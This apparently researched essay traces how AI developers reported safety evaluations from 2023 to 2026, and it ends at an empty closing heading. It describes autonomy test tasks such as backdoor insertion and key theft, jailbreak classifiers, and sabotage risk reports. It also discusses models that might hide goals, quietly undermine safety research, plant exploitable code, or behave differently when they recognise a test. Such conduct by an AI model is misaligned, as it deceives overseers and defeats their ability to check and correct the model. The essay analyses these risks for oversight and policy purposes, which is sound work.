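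The technical report released at launch describes how Google organised these evaluations but gives few results. The model's developers ran their own tests during training. A separate group then ran "assurance" tests on prompts the developers hadn't seen, covering Google's content policies and dangerous capabilities such as biological hazards, persuasion and cybersecurity. Outside groups looked for blind spots in areas including those in the White House commitments. Google published no findings from the assurance or outside tests but promised more detail in a later report.

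Google published figures on factual accuracy that compared Gemini Pro with a version of the same model that had not received training aimed at factual errors. The training cut the share of inaccurate answers from 7.9% to 3.4%. On questions with no good answer, such as those built on a false premise, the model acknowledged the problem 69% of the time, up from zero. This is a better experiment than most of the comparisons in the GPT-4 card because the two versions differed mainly in the training that Google wanted to assess.

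Google also had model cards for Gemini, but in December it described them as internal documentation that would inform "appropriate external communication". A company can evidently follow the 2018 proposal internally without publishing the card.

In 2024 Google issued a revised edition of *Gemini*, which included a public card for Ultra and a summary of the dangerous-capability tests:

- In hacking exercises, the models solved various entry-level problems but struggled with those that required longer planning.
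- In one-to-one conversations, they sometimes deceived or influenced human participants, with mixed results overall.
- On tasks involving acquiring resources and self-improvement, based on the 2023 study by Kinniment and colleagues, agents built on the models were not close to succeeding at most.
- Experts judged answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google graded more than 360 closed questions on chemical hazards. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

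This covers more ground than the weapons and autonomy sections of the GPT-4 card, though Google reported its conclusions without scores. The revised edition also describes the outside testing, in which a small number of independent groups had access to a December 2023 version of Ultra for several weeks. The groups chose their own methods and wrote their own reports. They could query the model but not inspect its internal workings, and they did most of their testing with the safety filters on. Google did not name the groups or publish their findings.

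Google had promised to update the report before Ultra became generally available. The revised edition still describes developers' access to Ultra as still to come, so Google seems to have kept that promise at least for developers. Google published the dangerous-capability results for Pro after the public had already been using the model. Under a strict reading of the White House commitments, Google might not have had to publish such results for Pro, because the pledge covered only models beyond the existing frontier and Pro scored below GPT-4 on most of Google's text benchmarks.

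### The baseline at the end of 2023

The table shows what the public could read around the time of each release. It uses Gemini 1.0 for Google because that was the company's flagship model at the end of 2023.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Same day, March | With the release, July | With the release, July | Same day as Pro and before Ultra, December |
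| Main safety tests | Expert probing, harmful requests, false answers | Harmful prompts, bias, honesty | Red teaming, hostile prompts, toxicity, truthfulness | Factual accuracy; content tests without scores |
| Example result | Toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard test | 4 harmful responses to 328 prompts | Violations per person per hour down from 1.8 to 0.45 (7B) | Inaccurate answers down from 7.9% to 3.4% (Pro) |
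| Outside involvement | More than 50 experts, and the Alignment Research Center | Biosecurity experts, in a separate post | Contract workers and vendors among 350 red teamers | Unnamed groups, no findings |
| Weapons, cyberattack, autonomy | Findings on all three, few numbers | Biology only, in a post 15 days later, no scores | Weapons findings "marginal", no details | Biological and cyber tests mentioned, no results |
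| Reason for release | Safeguards judged sufficient, no defined threshold | None in the announcement | Benefits of openness | Internal review, no grounds given |

The four companies all published a document at or near release and tested for harmful content. Each chose its own prompts and its own definition of harm, so readers could not use the figures to rank the models. For example, comparing Claude 2's four bad answers in 328 with Llama 2's 0.45 violations an hour does not show which model was safer.

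The companies had no common practice on the more serious questions. Only OpenAI published findings on weapons, hacking and autonomy in the main document at launch, and only OpenAI named an outside organisation and described that organisation's findings. Only Meta publicly defended its method of release. No company stated in advance what result would have stopped it from releasing its model.

Because of these differences, whether safety reporting later declined depends on which 2023 document a critic starts from. A 2025 report with no dangerous-capability results would be a step back from the GPT-4 card, but roughly level with what Google published in December 2023. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) in fact lists four areas of dangerous capability from a published safety framework, and a government body among the outside testers. Critics of Google's 2025 reporting have a stronger case on timing,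 since in 2023 even the least informative of these documents was available on the day the public got the model.

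## How reports in 2024 began to test models against stated thresholds

In 2023, safety documents mostly listed possible harms and described what a model did wrong, but did not specify how bad a result would have to be to stop the release. During 2024, some of the leading developers began to set such limits in advance and to report whether each new model had reached them.

Anthropic and OpenAI had set their first limits in safety frameworks published in late 2023. Anthropic's updated *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's protections kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic gives each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), and higher levels require stricter protections.

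OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and OpenAI rates a model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each. The table paraphrases the levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model's rating with its safeguards in place determines what OpenAI may do with it.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do |
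|---|---|---|
| Low | Help about as much as a textbook or search engine | Release it |
| Medium | Meaningfully help existing experts make a known weapon | Release it |
| High | Let an expert develop a new kind of threat, or meaningfully help someone with basic training make a weapon | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone make a known one, or do the whole job itself with connected equipment | Only work that makes it safer |

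Getting from a risk level to a release decision takes several steps. The developer starts with a threat, such as someone with one undergraduate biology course using the model to make a pathogen. It then sets a threshold for how much help from the model would be too much. Nobody can ethically test that directly, so the developer picks a substitute, such as having volunteers answer questions with and without the model. It compares the score with a cut-off, assigns a level, and checks what the framework allows at that level. The reasoning can fail at any of these steps. For example, the questions may have little to do with making a pathogen, or the testers may not have drawn out the model's full capability.

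OpenAI acknowledged that its Preparedness Framework's definitions from Medium upwards were speculative. Its sample scorecard had "X%" in place of actual cut-offs, and OpenAI never put a number on "meaningfully". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi was glad the framework existed, but thought some of the thresholds were too high and that it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

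### Claude 3, from test score to safety level

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the model card for Claude 3, is the best place to follow these steps, because Anthropic printed its cut-offs. For autonomy, the threat was a model that could gather resources and survive with no human stepping in to stop it. Anthropic chose five tasks as signs of this ability:

- adding a secret backdoor to Flask, a common tool for building websites
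- fine-tuning an open-source language model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase
- breaking into a service like Anthropic's own to steal users' access keys
- setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals keys without the customer noticing
- writing a worm that uses a language model to spread between unprotected computers

A model would reach the warning level for ASL-3 if it passed at least half of the five tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded in at least one attempt in ten. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, failed at least three tasks, so it passed at most two and stayed below the warning level. Anthropic also found Opus below its cut-offs for biology and hacking, so it rated the whole Claude 3 family ASL-2. It released the models with the protections for that level, including security against opportunistic thieves and automatic detection of dangerous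 requests.

The tests were less precise than the arithmetic suggests. Anthropic sometimes used an easier version of a task, reasoning that a model that failed it would also fail the real one. Opus passed an easier version of the fake-service task. Anthropic also sometimes stopped before ten attempts, for instance when the model made no meaningful progress. But a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and five in a row about 59% of the time. The lack of progress is probably better evidence that a model can't do the task than the number of failures.

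For biology, the model would cross the threshold if non-experts answered bioweapon-related questions more than 25% more accurately with it than with Google alone, or if it beat Claude 2.1 by 25% on either of two question sets. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low so that crossing it would start a discussion with experts and a close reading of the transcripts. In the trial, people using a version without safeguards saved time and had what Anthropic considered a minor gain in accuracy. People using the version with safeguards had no gain.

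Anthropic didn't publish the size of the minor gain, or say whether the 25% threshold meant a relative increase or percentage points. If volunteers got 40% of the questions right with Google, the threshold would have been 50% on the first reading and 65% on the second.

The hacking result depended more on judgement. To cross the threshold, the model had to succeed at least 20% of the time in at least two of six classes of problem, and Anthropic's security experts had to see professional-level intuition in the transcripts. Opus scored 30% on one task that involved finding a vulnerability, but the experts noted that it had needed substantial hints and judged that it had not crossed the threshold. That seems a fair reading, but experts could also discount future high scores after seeing them.

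### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a verdict without the numbers

Three months later, Anthropic published much less. Its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* explains that the company's policy required the full set of tests only after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of that increase. Yet it solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, so a trigger based on effective compute can miss a large jump in ability.

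Anthropic tested the model anyway, and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version. Anthropic had set numerical "thresholds of concern" for weapons, hacking and autonomy. If the model had exceeded one, a council of staff and outside experts would have considered further tests or stronger protections. Anthropic reported that the model did not exceed the thresholds and rated it ASL-2. It did not publish the thresholds or the scores on these tests, so readers could not check the comparison.

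### GPT-4o's scorecard and its 87-day lag

In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company rated a model in each category of its framework.

| Category | OpenAI's bar for Medium | Some of the results | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time for key tasks | Solved 19% of high-school, 0% of college and 1% of professional hacking puzzles, with ten tries at each | Low |
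| Biological threats | Meaningfully helps existing experts | 69% on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting | Low |
| Persuasion | Persuades about as well as typical human writing | Text beat professional writers in 3 of 12 cases | Medium |
| Autonomy | Reliably chains varied actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks in a simple codebase | 0% in 100 trials of self-replication tasks; solved 19% of 477 software problems | Low |

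To test persuasion, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions, compared with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases, so OpenAI judged that its text had marginally crossed into Medium risk, while its voice stayed at Low. In a survey of more than 3,800 people, AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and AI conversations 65% as much as human ones. A week later, both AI effects were close to zero.

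A model's overall rating is its highest rating in any category. GPT-4o was rated Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories, so its overall rating was Medium. The framework permits release at Medium, so the persuasion result did not block the launch.

OpenAI set its persuasion cut-offs before the study but didn't publish them, so readers can't tell why three wins in twelve counted as Medium, or why 78% of the human effect didn't count as "comparable", the word the framework uses to define Medium. The hacking test fits its threshold even less well. Medium depends on how much the model speeds up a human attacker, but OpenAI reported how many of 172 puzzles the model could solve by itself, and a model that fails a puzzle alone might still save a professional hours of work.

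OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published its system card 87 days later, on 8 August. On launch day, OpenAI said that the model did not score above Medium in any category and that more than 70 outside experts had tested it. The company had promised in its framework to publish a scorecard with a rating for each category, before and after safeguards. In late July it added a short scorecard to its GPT-4o web page that gave only the overall rating. The public first saw the scores in August, and learned then that persuasion was the category rated Medium.

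OpenAI couldn't have published the whole card when it released the model in May, but it could have published its framework test results, as it had done with GPT-4's safety results a year earlier. By its own account, it had run a final round of these tests before launch, and most of them concerned text. The model released in May produced only text, while much of the card is about voice, which outside experts were still testing in late June. METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, also did their assessments after the text launch.

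### Llama 3, Gemini and the missing threshold

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports two uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it. Meta's studies were among the more carefully designed tests of 2024, but the company did not name a threshold for either.

In the weapons study, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. The teams had either no formal scientific training or a moderate amount. The control teams used only the internet, while the other teams also had Llama 3, with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant papers. Experts then scored each plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy and the chance of avoiding detection. Llama 3 made no significant difference, and Meta concluded that releasing it carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

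The hacking study had 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each attempted one challenge using only the internet, then a similar one using both the internet and Llama 3. Again, the model did not significantly improve performance. Because the volunteers used Llama 3 second, practice should have made it look more helpful than it was. The negative result is therefore fairly convincing, unless the volunteers were tired or the second challenge was harder.

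A small study may find no significant effect even when a real one exists. Meta's paper describes a preliminary study to check that the weapons sample would be large enough, but doesn't give the number of teams or the smallest effect the main study could have detected. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants and for covering short periods. Meta's hacking study had many more participants, but the company's weapons exercise lasted only six hours.

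Meta also didn't say how much uplift would have led it to withhold Llama 3. A threshold is arguably more important for a downloadable model, because the developer can't recall the model once it is released. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's paper on the hacking tests, recommends running Llama 3 with Llama Guard 3, a filter that can block requests for help with cyberattacks, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

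The purpose of Google's reports changed in the same way over a longer period. *Gemini* reported, for instance, that without hints the models generally failed to notice opportunities to modify the systems around them, but it did not compare its findings with stated danger levels. *Gemini 2.5*, published in 2025, compared its results with the "Critical Capability Levels" in Google's safety framework. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of them, but it was so much better at helping with cyberattacks than earlier Gemini models that Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. This is a sensible use of a threshold, since safeguards take time to prepare.

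### o1 and the version that OpenAI tested

On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested it beforehand, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion and weapons, and Low for hacking and autonomy.

Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse on some of the card's tests than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released earlier. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run the framework tests on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before it was finished. That checkpoint was worse at following instructions than the released o1. Roon said that OpenAI had to write more of these cards because progress was so rapid, and that the tests were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous, not to show off their abilities.

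Zvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that results from a weaker model can't show that a stronger one is safe, which defeats the purpose of the tests. Zvi asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later. Zvi also claimed that there was no proper o1 card apart from the outside testers' reports. That probably goes too far, because Roon's first comment was only about "some of these benchmarks", and Zvi couldn't tell which version OpenAI had used in other parts of the card.

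Zvi's main criticism, that the o1 card presented the checkpoint's results as o1's, still holds. The Alignment Research Center had also tested weaker versions of GPT-4 in 2023, but OpenAI explained that in the GPT-4 card.

### From "below the threshold" to "safe to release"

OpenAI's rule forbids it to release a model that is still rated High or Critical after safeguards. A model rated Medium or below is not necessarily safe, but developers tend to treat a result below the threshold as if it showed that the model is. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) assesses whether Amazon's model "can be considered safe with respect to the threshold" for weapons. That is a narrower claim than saying the model is safe, and its reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

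The main objection in 2024 concerned elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools or training. Testers measure only what they manage to elicit:

actual capability = measured capability + capability the testers failed to elicit

If a test understates a model's abilities by enough, a dangerous model can score below the threshold. METR's test of o1 suggests that the gap can be very large. In results that Zvi quotes from o1's system card, METR found that o1 did about as well as people who had two hours per task. But it estimated that around 70% of the model's failures were probably spurious, caused by problems such as misusing the tools provided. Suppose a model fails 50 tasks out of 100 and 35 of those failures are spurious. Fixing the problems behind them could raise its score from 50% to as much as 85%.

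The developers knew that their tests could understate what a model can do, and they responded in several ways. OpenAI aimed to test the "worst known case", including versions it had trained for the misuse in question. Anthropic ran its Claude 3 tests on a version of Opus that refused less often. It acknowledged that it might still have under-elicited the model's biology skills, but wrote that it had built extra margin into its thresholds for this reason and would keep testing. In the o1 card, OpenAI called its results a lower bound on the model's abilities and said it would also rely on gradual release and on monitoring how people used the model. Zvi answered that a judgement of safety needs an upper bound.

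The margin is the best of these replies because it allows for some error in the tests. It works only if the capability the testers missed is smaller than the gap between the warning threshold and the point of danger. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do 80% of a set of tasks, and the developer sets the warning at 50%. A model that scores 40% is safe if better elicitation would add 20 points, but not if it would add 45. Anthropic did not say how large its margin was, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was large enough. The reply is more convincing where the model was far from success, as when Claude 3 Opus made no meaningful progress on the hacking tests without hints, than where results were borderline. Monitoring can catch some mistakes after release, but only while the developer controls access to the model.

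A low score also gives little information about dangers outside the framework. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares a later edition of OpenAI's framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk and finds that it gives low priority to testing for 21 of them. That finding somewhat overstates the problem, since OpenAI wrote the framework for catastrophes and covers other harms elsewhere in its system cards, though without thresholds that could stop a release.

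Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic rated all its models ASL-2 until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections of ASL-3. At OpenAI, an advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends a rating, but under the 2023 framework the company's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can overrule the leadership.

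## Capability, safeguards and risk reports as separate documents

In 2023 and 2024, a developer's evidence for placing a model at a risk level usually appeared in a system card, among results on bias, refusals and false answers. From October 2024, Anthropic and then OpenAI began putting this evidence in separate documents, each presenting an argument for a conclusion that the company's leaders must accept or reject.

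A **capability report** uses test results to argue that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. A **safeguards report** argues that the protections around a model are adequate for its capabilities. A **risk report** weighs capabilities, behaviour and safeguards together and states how much risk remains.

The differences between these documents are clearest for a model that is dangerous without safeguards and acceptable with them. The imaginary Larkspur 2, for example, gives usable nerve-agent instructions in 30 of 100 attempts without its filters and in one of 100 with them.

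| Document | Question | Answer for Larkspur 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability report | Could the bare model give someone dangerous help? | Yes, it is over the threshold |
| Safeguards report | Would the protections stop a determined person from getting that help? | Probably, if staff quickly spot and fix the rare failures |
| Risk report | How much danger remains across everything the company runs? | Low, but higher than for the chatbot alone, because some employees use an unfiltered copy |
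| System card | How does this product behave, and how did the company test it? | Both test results, alongside findings on bias, accuracy and much else |

A system card can contain all the evidence in the other three documents without using it to support a conclusion. A safeguards report needs more than the one-in-100 figure, because an attacker who could try 1,000 times would get about ten usable answers. Larkspur would also need to show that it would notice and ban the attacker well before 1,000 attempts. If Larkspur let people download the model, it probably couldn't write a convincing safeguards report, because users could remove the filters.

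### Anthropic's reports from October 2024

Anthropic introduced capability and safeguards reports in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the procedure. A fourfold increase in effective compute still triggers full testing, and so do six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Staff must then make four points in the capability report:

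- They have identified the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe.
- Their tests give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills.
- A realistic attacker could not get much more out of it, even with the safety training removed.
- They have estimated how the results might change before the next round of tests.

The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the model is far enough below the threshold. If they approve the release, they must share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing the model. The Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

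To keep the weaker safeguards, staff must show that a model is safely below a threshold. If they can't, Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed it and must write a safeguards report, which the same two people judge and must approve again at least once a year. For protection against misuse, the report must cover seven matters, including layered defences, attacks by testers, quick repair of any failures, and rules for trusted users who get a less restricted version. Anthropic set no pass mark for the testers' attacks, saying that the right mark depends on factors such as how fast the company can respond to a jailbreak.

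This was a different kind of rule from the one Anthropic had applied to Claude 3, under which a model reached the warning level by passing half of five named tasks. Anthropic gave up such fixed tests because they could miss new dangers or set off false alarms, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. These are good reasons, but readers can assess an argument only if they can see it, whereas anyone could check whether Claude 3 Opus had passed two tasks or three.

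Anthropic promised the public only summaries of the reports, without sensitive details, when it released a model. The board and the trust would receive the reports, some employees would see a lightly redacted version, and other staff would see summaries. If Anthropic kept a model for its own use, it expected to give details of the tests to a US government body instead. Under these rules, it could have used a very capable model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

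A summary can leave out problems that the full report records. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page that some of its recent tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Its internal capability report had recorded the problem. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model, and it may have been right, but outsiders who read only that a model was "below the threshold" could not have known about the problem.

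### OpenAI's version of April 2025

OpenAI adopted a similar pair of documents when it revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. A capabilities report replaced the old scorecard. A new safeguards report had to identify the ways severe harm could happen, match each to a protection, give evidence that the protection works, and estimate the remaining risk. As under the earlier framework, an internal group advises and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI also dropped the ratings Low and Medium, keeping only High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion, a category in which it had rated GPT-4o Medium.

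OpenAI's reports are internal as well. It promised to tell the public what it had tested, the results in each category, and why it had decided to release the model. For a model rated High, it would add information about the safeguards, summarised or redacted where necessary. In practice, OpenAI puts this material in the system card, as it did in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High for biological and chemical risk. Readers have only one document to find, but it summarises an argument they can't see in full.

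### The ASL-3 safeguards report for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it published a 25-page safeguards report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, alongside the system card. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It therefore applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, as its policy required. Anthropic argues in the report that those safeguards were good enough.

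The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones about weapons. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on many questions, because someone making a weapon would need many answers. In a test earlier that year, prototype classifiers had cut the success rate of thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards and paid outsiders who found universal jailbreaks. To prevent theft, it required two people to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its network, since the weights are so large that a slow transfer would give staff time to notice.

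Anthropic acknowledged several limits. A narrower jailbreak might still get a single dangerous answer from the model, and the new filters covered weapons but not, for example, cyberattacks. The security standard also did not cover some thieves, such as government hackers who specifically target Anthropic.

Anthropic had widened that exclusion eight days before the release. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, stopped requiring protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from a theft. That is a reasonable argument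 about weapons, but the company still relaxed its own requirement just before it had to meet it, and readers of the safeguards report would need the policy's change log to see exactly what had changed.

### The pilot sabotage report

A safeguards report of this kind mainly covers people misusing a model, while Anthropic's next report covered harm that a model might cause by itself. Anthropic's policy already required an argument about such harm for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic did not yet have such a model and wrote the report as practice.

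In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, released on 28 October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might quietly do poor work on safety research, or plant a weakness in code that a future model could exploit.

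The report focuses on Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and they thought it lacked the skill to carry out complicated sabotage undetected. They relied on these two general points but did not consider them sufficient, so they also examined the most plausible routes to harm one at a time. Their evidence was weaker for one-off actions than for lasting goals. This makes sense, because a constant goal should leave traces in many tests, while a single bad decision in an unusual situation might leave none.

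Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) has two other limits. It mostly describes the situation up to 20 August, when the main draft was finished, but Anthropic published it 69 days later, after releasing a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also removed some text that could help people misuse its models or that was commercially sensitive. An internal team and METR saw the removed text, commented on whether the cuts were appropriate, and published reviews.

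### Google's framework report for Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, separate from the model card. In substance it is a capability report. Google claimed that the model had reached none of the framework's Critical Capability Levels.

In some areas, the evidence was closer to the threshold than that verdict suggests. On weapons, Google found the model's answers accurate and occasionally usable, but generally not new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help an attacker with low or medium resources. On hacking, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The older set was therefore no longer very useful for measuring how dangerous the model was, and the conclusion depended heavily on the newer one. The score of zero on the newer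 set doesn't show how far the model got before it failed.

Google described its tests for misalignment as exploratory. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend. Gemini 3 Pro almost always passed three tests of whether it understood its own situation, which no earlier model had solved consistently. Its output also sometimes expressed suspicion that a task was artificial, and in one run its written reasoning included a complaint about losing trust in reality. A model that recognises a test might behave differently outside it, so good behaviour in any of the tests is less reassuring. Because Google placed the model below every threshold, its framework did not call for a safeguards argument like the one Anthropic had made for Claude Opus 4.

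### From single models to the whole company

In early 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming difficult to establish and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed that threshold. It published Opus 4.6's report on 10 February 2026, shortly after the model's launch.

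Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the capability and safeguards reports with risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significant risks beyond those of the public ones. At a minimum, the internal models covered include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the analysis, in a system card or elsewhere. For an internal model that the reports must cover, it has 30 days to do so.

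A risk report must describe the possible catastrophes, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and review noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report. Capability and safeguards reports did not have to weigh benefits.

Anthropic has changed the reporting rules repeatedly since then, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

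| Version | Date | Main effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Introduces capability and safeguards reports |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | Change thresholds and the security standard, but add no new kind of report |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Introduces periodic risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Lets staff use internal feedback to improve a report before it is final |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review, and requires its approval of the reviewers |
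| 3.3 | May 2026 | Refines when Anthropic must analyse one model between reports |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction; lets a report stop at a date up to 30 days before publication |

Most of these changes gave outsiders more information or influence, but version 3.4 also reduced access inside the company. Anthropic had promised to show the complete text to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show it to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The change matters because Anthropic had described its many informed employees as a check on excessive redaction.

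### The first periodic report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 runs to more than 100 pages and rates four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up dangerously | Very low |
| Someone makes a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
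| Someone makes a new and far worse type | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The wider scope covers questions that a system card for one model would probably miss. The section on known weapons covers both Claude Opus 4.6, with ASL-3 protections, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model Anthropic still ran under the lighter ASL-2 protections. An attacker would pick whichever model gave the most help for the least trouble, and that could be the older one. The sabotage section also considers a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests, and Claude Gov, a version for government customers.

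Anthropic also measures marginal and absolute risk separately. Marginal risk is the danger its systems add to what other companies' models already pose. Absolute risk, as the report uses the term, is the danger the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company can make its marginal risk look small by pointing to reckless competitors, so a high absolute risk is harder to excuse.

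Anthropic concluded that all four risks were low, and that its continued work passed a cost-benefit test for society because it kept the company in a position to do useful things. The cost-benefit claim is the hardest part of the report to check. Outsiders can examine a test of biology knowledge, but their judgment of the "benefits from Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company" depends largely on how much they trust Anthropic to use its position well.

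Reports on single models continued. Between its first two periodic reports, Anthropic issued one on Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model its best-aligned release so far but thought it could still sometimes act in concerning ways.

### The eight claims of August 2026

Anthropic published its second periodic report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report included an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to ship and might never have disclosed under the 2024 policy.

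The report is 186 pages long, and the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* found its treatment of misalignment more formal than its treatment of automated research or weapons. The August 2026 *Risk Report* divides this argument into eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm.
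3. Severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
4. Severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has a low expected harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
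8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

This structure lets a reader see which claims carry the most weight. For pervasive misalignment, the reasoning amounts roughly to a multiplication:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × chance that it leads to a catastrophic attempt × chance that safeguards fail

Anthropic describes these chances in words, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the misalignment exists, a 20% chance that it leads to an attempt, and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. The risk is then 0.08%. If the chance of misalignment were 10%, the risk would be 0.8%. "Somewhat likely" to work is a weak claim for safeguards against a catastrophe, and it is tolerable only if the third claim is correct and the misalignment almost certainly doesn't exist.

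Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments. Its earlier models did not have the problem, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour are somewhat reassuring, its actual training methods are somewhat unlikely to have caused the problem, and its tests of the finished models did not reveal it. Each argument alone supports at most a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but the first and last both depend on what tests can detect. If models behave better when they recognise a test, both could be wrong. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the chance that the models' covert capabilities are stronger than it believes or could change suddenly as models grow.

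The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well catch gaps in the reasoning or calculation mistakes, but its approval is weak evidence on the main question, because a model with hidden bad goals would also have a reason to approve.

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it explained that it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The new rating reflects greater doubt about how the models behave, and doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had found a specific route to catastrophe. Because the ratings aren't numerical, readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold. They can see that it rose and why, which would have been hard to work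 out by comparing two system cards.

### Whether explicit arguments are worth the weaker promises

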